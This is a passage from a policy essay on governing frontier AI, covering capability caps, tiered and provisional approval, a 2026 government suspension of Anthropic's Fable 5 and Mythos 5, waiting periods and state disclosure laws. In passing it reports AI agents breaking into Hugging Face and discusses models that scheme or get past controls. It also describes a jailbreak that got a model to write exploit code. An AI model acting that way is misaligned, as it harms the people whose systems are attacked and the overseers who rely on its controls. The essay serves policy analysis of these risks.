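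Under a common cap, rivals would also catch up with the leaders. A company that is 10 points behind on the capability index and gains 13.3 points a year would take about nine months to catch a leader held at the cap. The leader would then have to compete on price and service, and would have a strong reason to lobby for a cap just above its own best model. A freeze that held every company at its own present level would instead give the leader legal protection from competition. A common cap is fairer and would not reward whoever took the most risk before the law came into force.

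Even the choice of measure can favour one company. Manheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more pieces per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per piece. An unadjusted comparison would place Anthropic's models closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would be easy, and Ivanov did so in his study. The two companies' published curves still aren't comparable, because each company measured loss on its own data. A regulator would need to supply a common set of texts.

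A capability cap has somewhat better political prospects than a universal refusal. Two leading companies have published figures that they used to guard closely, and both accept the idea of shared measures. Leicht thinks that Congress and the executive branch could soon be willing to constrain AI progress without waiting for an agreement with China. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, writes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and expects China and open-source AI to remain the main points of dispute. A bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. A cap slightly above today's best models might attract enough support, since no one would lose anything at first. A cap low enough that inability still holds for cyberattack would mean withdrawing popular products, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed that.

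## Provisional and tiered approval

A regulator that can't approve a model for everyone may still be able to approve more limited use. For example, it might let a hundred power companies use the model to look for weaknesses in their own software. Tiered approval gives different users different kinds of access. Provisional approval lapses unless the developer supplies specified evidence.

Neither provisional nor tiered approval has to lower the standard. If the developer can show that the power companies' use stays within the risk tolerance, the regulator is granting an approval with a narrow scope. If the developer can't, the regulator is granting a waiver and should record it as one.

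### Dividing the permission

The regulator can vary permission by user, capability, setting, scale and time. Anthropic varied access by user and capability when it split one model into Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In Fable 5, the public version, classifiers (separate AI systems that detect possible misuse) pass requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

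The setting is where and how the model runs. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments. Perez points out that development continued.

Limits on scale and time reduce the number of chances for something to go wrong. Suppose one session in a billion leads to a serious attack. If 100 organisations each run 1,000 sessions a day for 100 days, they will run 10 million sessions in total, with about a 1% chance of an attack. A public product with 100 million sessions a day will run 10 billion in the same period, leading to about ten attacks on average.

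That reasoning applies to misuse but less well to misalignment, because trustworthy users don't stop a model from scheming, and one copy inside the developer's own network may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers usually give their own staff access first. That may be the wrong order for limiting misalignment risk, since Anthropic considers internal use more dangerous.

### What a provisional approval must state

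The approval should describe the permitted activity closely enough for an inspector to tell when the developer has gone beyond it. "Defensive cybersecurity" is too vague, because finding a weakness is the first step both in fixing it and in exploiting it. The approval for the power companies might look like this:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | 100 named companies may test their own software with the model, on the developer's servers |
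| Evidence due | A misuse report every 30 days, and an outside test of the safeguards by day 90 |
| Automatic end | Day 180, a report more than a week late, or any copy of the weights outside the approved servers |
| Power to withdraw | The regulator's chief inspector, at any time, with a hearing for the developer within five days |

The approval should end on events that an outsider can check. If it ends when "the risk becomes unacceptable", the developer will dispute whether that has happened and keep operating in the meantime. The approval should also specify who can restore it after a withdrawal, and on what evidence.

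The regulator has to ask for evidence that the developer can gather during the permitted use. A limited release can quickly show whether users can get around the safeguards. Like any test of behaviour, it provides much less evidence about scheming. Provisional approval therefore suits a developer that lacks evidence about misuse better than one that can't rule out misalignment.

A provisional approval can stay in place without the promised evidence, as a case from American drug regulation shows. Under its accelerated approval programme, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious condition on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the manufacturer agrees to confirm the benefit later. In 1996 the FDA approved midodrine this way, for people whose blood pressure drops dangerously when they stand up. By 2010 it still had no adequate confirming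 studies and proposed to withdraw the drug. Patients and doctors objected, and the FDA left it on the market while it sought more data.

Midodrine's manufacturer could keep selling the drug without the evidence because the FDA had to act to stop it. If an AI developer's permission expired automatically, the developer would have to act to keep it. Congress addressed the problem differently in 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. An AI regulator could similarly withhold provisional approval until outside testers had access to the model and had begun work. But it would have to set much shorter deadlines than the FDA does. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) notes that developers release frontier models every few months, while the FDA can take years to act.

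### The Mythos and Fable episode

The United States tried something like conditional permission in June 2026, without having planned to. In April, Anthropic had given its model Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber-defenders and makers of critical software through Project Glasswing. At the time, it considered no existing safeguards strong enough for a public release. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

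Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June. Outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour) without finding one. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

Three days later, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

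The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With certain prompts, they had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic complied but objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, that the bypass was narrow, and that other public models could find the same weaknesses without any bypass. It also said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm. Anthropic thought applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

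On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The administration had not publicly explained how it chose them, according to *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026). The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026).

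Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

### Lessons for conditional permission

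The government's first tier failed immediately because Anthropic couldn't tell which users belonged in it. A tier of named institutions worked better. Those institutions regained access to Mythos 5 before the public regained access to Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, because a regulator can accept a more dangerous product when it has more control over who uses it. Before approving a tier, a regulator should require the developer to show that it can tell which users belong in each group and cut off one group without affecting the rest.

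It is less clear that the new safeguard made anyone much safer. Anthropic tested eight models and found that all of them, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If so, the classifier blocked something attackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. These are mostly the company's own accounts, and the government did not publish its directive.

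Perez sees some merit in how the episode ended. Anthropic withdrew the models and fixed the defect, the government checked the fix, and access returned in stages, a more orderly process than existing laws provide for. Sexton is more critical, because the directive did not follow a systematic evaluation and the administration did not explain why it lifted the restrictions. Sexton also doubts that a similar report about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have led to the same order. Without a published rule, officials would find it hard to disprove that suspicion even if they had acted in good faith.

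A rule could have specified how serious a jailbreak must be to end an approval. After the episode, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. A regulator could set the score at which it withdraws approval, but it should do the scoring itself or have an independent tester do it.

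### The power to stop

The expiry of an approval only matters if someone can make the developer stop. Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies from several countries and international bodies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, which Perez defines as a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to halt. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, and two instruments each from China and South Korea.

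Most of the seven instruments apply to a service or its use, for example by suspending the service or revoking a customer's licence. Only those of the EU and Vietnam, and one of South Korea's, provide for stopping a system in operation. None of the forty specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. In June, the government used export controls, and Anthropic carried out the halt itself.

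Perez found nothing in Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's or OpenAI's own frameworks about stopping a model that is already running.

Stopping an AI agent can also be difficult. The model, the program that directs it and the tools it uses may run on different companies' servers. If the developer shuts off the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has received, and the developer cannot recall emails or payments the agent has already sent.

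Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was usually legal authority. But for agents and other highly autonomous systems, it was technical capacity in 30 of 35 cases. Most of these systems were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents. The classification of autonomy was also the least reliable part of the study. Still, a regulator would be wise to make a developer rehearse a shutdown before approving an agent, because a legal power to stop it may not be enough.

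Perez proposes that an authority issuing an emergency order give its reasons, state the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the developer has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. Perez also discusses proposals for chips that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. Such chips would make a provisional approval lapse automatically, though someone would still have to decide when to renew it. No law that Perez surveyed applies to the chips themselves.

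### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a developer may finish a model, test it and perhaps sell it, but may not use it to develop more capable models until a set time has passed. A simple waiting period then lifts the restriction even if no one has learned anything in the meantime, whereas a provisional approval expires unless the developer has supplied evidence. A legislature could combine the two by requiring the developer to report its test results before the waiting period ends and letting a regulator extend it.

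Amodei has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for each frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. Under his proposal, a qualified agency would be able to extend the wait substantially. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial"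 because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate how much each measure would delay future capabilities. Lifland gives these medians:

| Measure | Main assumption | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; about 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
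| 14-day wait | Continues throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same two milestones |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

The pretraining delay has such a small effect because the company's researchers keep working and can apply what they learn when training starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. A waiting period can have a larger effect because it applies to each new AI model, so each generation starts helping to build the next one later. The total delay is less than the sum of the waiting periods because developers can keep using older models for research.

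These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions, and nobody has yet fully observed the process they describe. Lifland and colleagues expect a waiting period to have more effect if AI progress accelerates quickly, which is also when the danger is greatest. If new models speed up research only a little, a waiting period will burden developers little but also achieve little.

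As Lifland says, it is generous to assume that the wait covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's version applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by releasing a series of small updates that each stay below the threshold. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that completed a wait.

If Greenblatt is right about how hard it is to produce a high-assurance safety case, a developer couldn't do it even in 90 days. But 90 days would give testers a chance to find obvious problems before the model starts helping to design its successor, and would delay when the model could sabotage that work. Two weeks may not be enough even for that, since the fuller investigations METR has called for could take months.

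Inspectors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as developing more capable ones. Lifland and colleagues think this is feasible with some practice. Ideally, they would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but they would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. The exemption for testing would be especially hard to give up, because the wait is largely for testing.

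### How conditional permission fails

Provisional approval can become permanent if the regulator keeps renewing it without the evidence it asked for. Each renewal may look reasonable when no serious harm has occurred and the developer asks for only three more months. The regulator can make this pattern visible by publishing how many times it has renewed each approval and which reports are overdue. It could also reduce the permitted scale at each renewal to discourage the developer from delaying.

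A tier can also widen without new evidence. Project Glasswing began with roughly fifty partner organisations, and the government's June approval covered more than a hundred institutions. If each of 100 institutions has a 1% chance of leaking its access in a given year, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee, the chance that at least one will is about 63%. The regulator should therefore assess the risk from the tier as a whole instead of vetting each new member separately.

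Stolen weights would defeat almost every condition in an approval. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5, and could keep using it after the approval expired. A developer that offers a heavily restricted public product therefore has to protect its weights as carefully as if it offered only the unrestricted version. A regulator should not provisionally approve the publication of weights, since nobody could withdraw them later.

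Users' dependence makes it harder to let an approval expire. Anthropic said in June that the government had recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, three days after its launch. Those people could still use the company's older models, which must have made the withdrawal easier to bear. If the recall had come a year after launch, many businesses might have built their work around the new model. A regulator could require customers in essential services to keep a tested alternative, and could warn everyone of the expiry date when they sign up.

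Even partial restrictions can provoke anger when users don't expect them. The day after Fable 5's launch, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from AI researchers over limits on the model. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access to cutting-edge models in "an under the table fashion". A developer should tell users when a safeguard has changed or blocked an answer. Otherwise users can't tell a restriction from a fault, and researchers may draw false conclusions about what the model can do.

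### Political feasibility

Tiered release has better political prospects than refusal or a cap, because companies and the government already practise it. OpenAI complied with the government's request on GPT-5.6 under protest and released the model publicly by 9 July. Sexton recommends a mandatory system in which trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get access first, and every decision to block or release a model has a time limit and is as reversible as possible. CAISI would need more than its current $15 million a year to run this system, and Sexton wants its budget raised to at least $100 million.

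In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the June settlement a "fragile truce". Amodei has since proposed letting the government block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland supports giving it that power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

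A short waiting period also looks achievable. The head of a leading company has proposed one, and it would let developers keep selling their existing models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its pause, so investors don't seem to treat every delay as a disaster. But one day's share price is weak evidence of how they would react to a nine-month wait, which is closer to what Lifland and colleagues want.

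Automatic expiry will be harder to pass, and even harder to enforce. Developers will argue that a missed deadline shouldn't shut down a popular product, and customers will often agree. A legislature would do best to adopt the rule before the first provisional approval, when no product yet depends on the rule being weak.

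## Letting development continue with the risk disclosed

A government that can't get an automatic expiry date through a legislature can adopt a much weaker rule, which requires developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Under this rule, a developer that can't show its model is safe has to be honest about the danger but doesn't have to stop. American state law on frontier AI works roughly this way.

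### What three states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks and secures its model weights. Each must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use.

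New York nearly enacted a stricter rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it that June, would have barred large developers from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill didn't define "unreasonable". Developers would have judged their own models first, and the attorney general could then have asked a court for an injunction or a penalty of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for later violations. The ban would also have covered some internal deployment, because the bill's definition of "deploy" included a developer's use of its own model for anything except development, testing and legal compliance.

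AI companies wanted the bill to look more like California's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a text that copied California's law, SB 53, almost word for word. Legislators won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but not the ban, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

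Illinois followed on 6 July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that adds a yearly independent audit, Dougherty (2026) reported. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets auditors see unredacted documents and bars them from holding a financial interest in the developer. But auditors check whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether the risk is acceptable, so a developer whose framework tolerated a 5% chance of catastrophe could pass even a flawlessly conducted audit.

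| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Company disclosure statements and whistleblower rules in January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, of compliance |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
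| Ban on deployments that are too risky | None | None | None |

As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. The California, New York and Illinois laws all let the developer decide how much risk is too much, but they forbid it to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or break its own framework. The New York and Illinois laws also bar a developer from operating unless it has filed a statement of its names, addresses and main owners, with a fine of $1,000 a day for violations.

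The duty to follow its framework gives a company's voluntary promises some legal force, but the company can remove a promise if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. In California, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation may be the first test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

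All three laws may also miss many of the models that matter most, because they share a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with less, including some that advanced the frontier. Unless the statutes count compute differently than Anthropic does, the company could have released those models without the transparency report that SB 53 requires. California's Department of Technology must review the definition by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend a change.

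### The argument that a careful developer should go ahead

Disclosing a risk doesn't reduce it, so a government that chooses disclosure needs a reason to think stopping development would be worse. Greenblatt offers one, although he was writing about what companies should do.

He argues that rivals will build the technology anyway, so a company that paused alone would only drop out of the race. He also argues that a notably more careful company can use its models to reduce the danger from everyone else's, for instance by doing safety research that its rivals can adopt. If the company removes more risk this way than it adds, pausing alone would make the world more dangerous.

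Whether a careful company lowers the total risk by continuing depends on how much risk it adds and how much it removes from its rivals. Suppose rivals would impose a 10% risk of catastrophe if the company stopped. If it continues and adds an independent 2% risk of its own, it has to reduce the rivals' risk to about 8.2% to keep the total at 10%. That is a cut of nearly a fifth, which might be possible. But if the company has underestimated its own risk and the true figure is 5%, it has to cut the rivals' risk by almost half, to about 5.3%.

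Having a careful company at the frontier could also make its rivals more dangerous. They can copy its methods, steal its weights, or shorten their own testing to keep up. Greenblatt himself expects competition to force careful companies to behave much like the others, with only brief delays for safety. If he is right, keeping the careful company at the frontier has less benefit.

A company also can't easily know that it is the careful one. Greenblatt was judging companies from outside, but the people who decide whether to continue work inside them. He expects the leaders of less careful companies to reason the same way, and he expects company leaders in general to be more optimistic than he is about their own conduct. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. Published frameworks don't settle which company is most careful, since Stelling and colleagues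 scored Anthropic and OpenAI one percentage point apart.

The reasoning can also trap companies that sincerely want to reduce the risk. Imagine two companies that each think of themselves as the careful one and believe the following:

| What happens | Total risk, as each company sees it |
|---|---:|
| Both continue | 10% |
| Only the other company continues | 12% |
| Only this company continues | 6% |
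| Both stop | 1% |

Both would prefer that both stopped, but neither can be sure the other will. Each expects the other to continue, so each continues, and the risk stays at 10%. Neither would want to cheat on an agreement to stop, since continuing alone would raise the risk from 1% to 6%.

A regulator with power over a company and its rivals can stop them all together. Greenblatt's premise that rivals will continue would then be false, at least within one country, which is why he set aside the case of a pause imposed on everyone. His argument may justify one company's decision to continue, but it is a poor defence of a regulator that lets them all continue.

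A version of the argument still applies to countries, with foreign developers in place of domestic rivals. Its strength depends on how far ahead the country is and whether other governments would also agree to stop. A regulator could also take Greenblatt's reasoning literally and let only the most careful developer proceed. That would follow from his premises better than a disclosure law, which also lets the reckless companies continue. But it would give one company a monopoly on the most powerful AI, and the regulator would have to be sure it had picked the right one.

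### Who can use the information

Disclosure helps people who have a decision to make. A hospital choosing between two models can pick the one with better-documented safeguards, and an insurer can charge the developer of the other model more. A court hearing a negligence case can treat a published risk assessment as evidence that the developer foresaw the danger. Legislators can compare companies' safety frameworks and require the best existing practice.

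Much of the most useful material never reaches the public. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would threaten security. Under California's SB 53, incident reports and assessments of internal use go to officials and are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and governor an anonymised yearly report on incidents. The law doesn't let the officials who read the confidential material halt anything.

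The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but, as far as is known, injured no one. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

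Disclosure is least useful to people who never bought the product. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant can read its safety report and move, but nobody can escape an engineered pandemic by moving. Disclosure also does not settle whether a government may accept that risk on their behalf.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability gives outsiders some protection by making a developer pay for the harm it causes them. The three state laws add little to that protection. Only the attorney general can sue for their penalties, though the laws leave claims under other law intact. None of them requires developers to carry insurance.

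With compulsory insurance, a developer would pay for the risk before anything went wrong. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a cyberattack that costs $2 billion, a fair premium is $20 million a year before the insurer's own costs. A developer that halves the chance saves $10 million a year, and the insurer has reason to verify the reduction. For harms of this size, the approach could work well once insurers have data on enough incidents to estimate the odds.

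Liability can't put the right price on the risk of a global catastrophe, because no company could pay for one. Suppose a model has a 0.25% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, so the expected harm is $25 billion. A developer with $100 billion in assets could pay only 1% of the damage, so its expected liability is $250 million. An insurer would run out of money too, and after human extinction no one would be alive to bring a claim.

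Courts could instead charge developers far more than the actual damage when a small incident reveals a larger danger. But if such an incident had a 25% chance of occurring, the court would have to charge $100 billion to cover the expected $25 billion, which would take everything the developer owns.

Greenblatt suggests a system closer to cap-and-trade, in which the whole industry shares a permanent budget of roughly 0.25% existential risk. Companies would then pay for risk before any disaster happened. However, someone would have to measure each company's share of the risk, and a regulator that could do that reliably would have little reason to settle for disclosure.

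### Light rules now, with a government able to act later

A government that lets development continue can still prepare to intervene. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now while spending whatever it takes to become good at regulating.

They start from four assumptions. AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or which rules would suit them. A technology with so much military value will need some government oversight. And competent agencies take years to build. They argue that governments should therefore start building agencies now and hold off on detailed rules that will probably be wrong.

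They want confidential reporting to a federal agency as well as public disclosure, followed by audits, broader whistleblower protection, better government hiring, and a permanent mandate and more money for CAISI. These measures would cost taxpayers a lot but companies very little. By their estimate, an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want regulators, rather than legislatures, to define which models count as frontier because fixed thresholds go out of date, and the trouble with the states' 10²⁶ threshold suggests they are right.

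Winter and Bullock reject approval regimes on the merits. They say that a strict rule requiring developers to prove their systems safe first would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future, and that governments have a terrible record of predicting technology. They add that their own proposals should have the support of people who want stricter rules, because the proposals can pass.

That last point is persuasive, because every option that depends on a competent regulator would work better with the staff and information they want. But their fourth assumption also counts against waiting. If agencies take years to build and dangerous AI arrives sooner, a country with only light rules will have nothing else ready when it does. Some options also disappear in the meantime, since nobody can recall model weights that have been published or stolen.

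Winter and Bullock accept that substantive regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing. People will disagree about when that has happened, and companies will have an incentive to say it hasn't. Their own idea of if-then commitments, rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs, could help. A legislature could pass a disclosure law now that would become a refusal rule or a capability cap if no developer could show adequate safety by the time models reached a specified capability. Without such a trigger, their plan prepares well for universal failure but doesn't specify what a government should do when it happens.

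### Disclosures that never change a decision

Disclosure is failing if a company keeps reporting greater risks but still releases models on schedule. Greenblatt had a similar worry about safety tests. He thought some people were building tests that could support a safety case if the results were good but wouldn't change anyone's actions if they were bad.

He also forecast that companies probably wouldn't pause even if they thought they were imposing a 5% annual risk of existential catastrophe. At that rate, the risk over ten years is about 40%. He expected some companies to stop if their leaders put the risk above 50%, which is far higher than any limit a regulator would choose.

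A regulator could detect this kind of failure by requiring developers to state, before testing, which results would lead them to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. It could then publish how often those results occurred and what each company did. Greenblatt recommends that people write down in advance what evidence would change their minds, so that they don't slowly get used to danger. It would also be a warning sign if a company rewrote its list shortly before a major release.

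Anthropic's record is mixed by this measure. It raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August and paused the general release of new frontier models in November, but outsiders can't tell whether the risk report contributed to the pause.

### Why disclosure became law

SB 53 passed California's Senate 29 to 8 and its Assembly 45 to 7, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that critics called heavy-handed (Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported.

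Governors were the main obstacle to stronger rules in California and New York, where both legislatures had passed tougher bills. Even the ban that was dropped in New York would not have required developers to get approval before releasing a model.

A disclosure law is easier for a governor to sign because it places so little burden on the companies. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and disclosure takes no product off the market. No official has to decide whether a model is safe, or take the blame for a wrong decision. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that they want more information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster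 than detailed rules can.

This option is therefore the most politically feasible of those considered so far. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes their laws as a de facto national standard in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main threat is that Congress will override state AI laws, as the White House has urged. If the laws survive, New York's new AI office could add reporting requirements without new legislation, but the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8828* (2026) gives it no power to block a model because of the risk.

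## Who may accept the remaining risk on behalf of others

A developer that publishes an honest estimate of a 2% chance of catastrophe has informed the public without asking its permission. Waivers, freezes and provisional approvals raise the same problem. Under every option except a complete halt, someone decides that other people should bear the residual risk, which is safety engineers' term for the risk that remains after all safeguards.

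*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) suggests identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it, then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. A mountaineer who climbs alone holds all three roles. With frontier AI, a few executives decide and stand to gain a great deal, while billions of people face the danger without any say.

According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, it is normal in risk governance for the people in danger not to be the people responsible. Airline passengers can't inspect the aircraft, for example, but regulators can ground it. Most AI developers, by contrast, still decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

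### Six candidates

| | Represents those exposed | Gains from going ahead | Knows enough | Answers for it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | No | Yes, directly | About its own models | To courts and shareholders, up to the value of its assets |
| Company's safety board | No | Less, if members own no shares | Only what the company shows it | Mostly to the company |
| Regulator | Indirectly, within one country | Little | Yes, with full access and good staff | To courts and the legislature |
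| Elected legislature | Citizens of one country | Through growth, tax revenue and donations | Rarely, without advice | To voters |
| National leader | Citizens of one country, if elected | Through military power and prestige | Has secret intelligence, but relies on advisers | To voters, where elections are free |
| International body | The most people, through their governments | Depends on its members | Only if countries share secrets | Weakly |

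By default, AI companies decide how much risk to accept on behalf of others. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that developers implicitly choose an acceptable level of risk whenever they develop or deploy a model, and that they have strong incentives to judge that level acceptable in hindsight. Some company leaders proceed even though they think the risk is very high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of a 10% to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilisation. Amodei may be right that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, but the people exposed to the risk did not choose him to make that judgement for them.

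Employees can have a conflict of interest too. Joe Carlsmith, who took a job at Anthropic, acknowledged in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* that owning the company's equity carried "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

A safety board whose members own no shares would have less to gain, but a company that creates a board can usually change its powers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over the training of new models in a hypothetical US government AI project. A similar law could stop a company from overruling its own board. But it wouldn't give the experts a mandate to decide how much danger other people should face, because that is a question of values.

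A regulator can compare all the developers and may know things that no developer knows. Koessler and colleagues note that companies understand their models' capabilities, while governments have intelligence about who might misuse them. But an unelected official has no better mandate than a technical board to choose the risk limit. A legislature has that mandate and has to argue in public, so it is the best body to set the limit. However, few legislators could follow a dispute about scheming, so the legislature is poorly suited to deciding whether a particular model meets the limit.

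National leaders can act quickly and use secret information, but they are also the most tempted to treat AI as a contest. OpenAI wrote in its November statement that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A leader is better suited to ordering an emergency halt than to accepting a risk, because a successor can reverse a mistaken halt.

An international body would represent far more people. *Taking control* (2023) proposed moving frontier development into a secure international facility that would keep the risk of extinction below an acceptable level. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) thinks such a body would find it harder to approve further development than to stop it. Its members might need to share algorithms and other secrets to evaluate a new system, and governments that distrust one another may refuse. Carlsmith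 also worries that international restraint could concentrate power.

Expertise is also less reassuring to the public than to the experts. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* observes that, for people outside a field, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose a company puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that its analysis is badly mistaken and the true figure is 10%. An outsider should then put the risk at about 0.6%, mostly because of the possible mistake.

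None of the six could be held accountable after an extinction. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists three conditions for accountability: a flow of information, a forum for debate, and a judgement with consequences. No forum would exist after everyone had died, so accountability has to come beforehand, through public hearings on near misses and penalties for excessive risks that happened to turn out well.

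### What could justify imposing a risk

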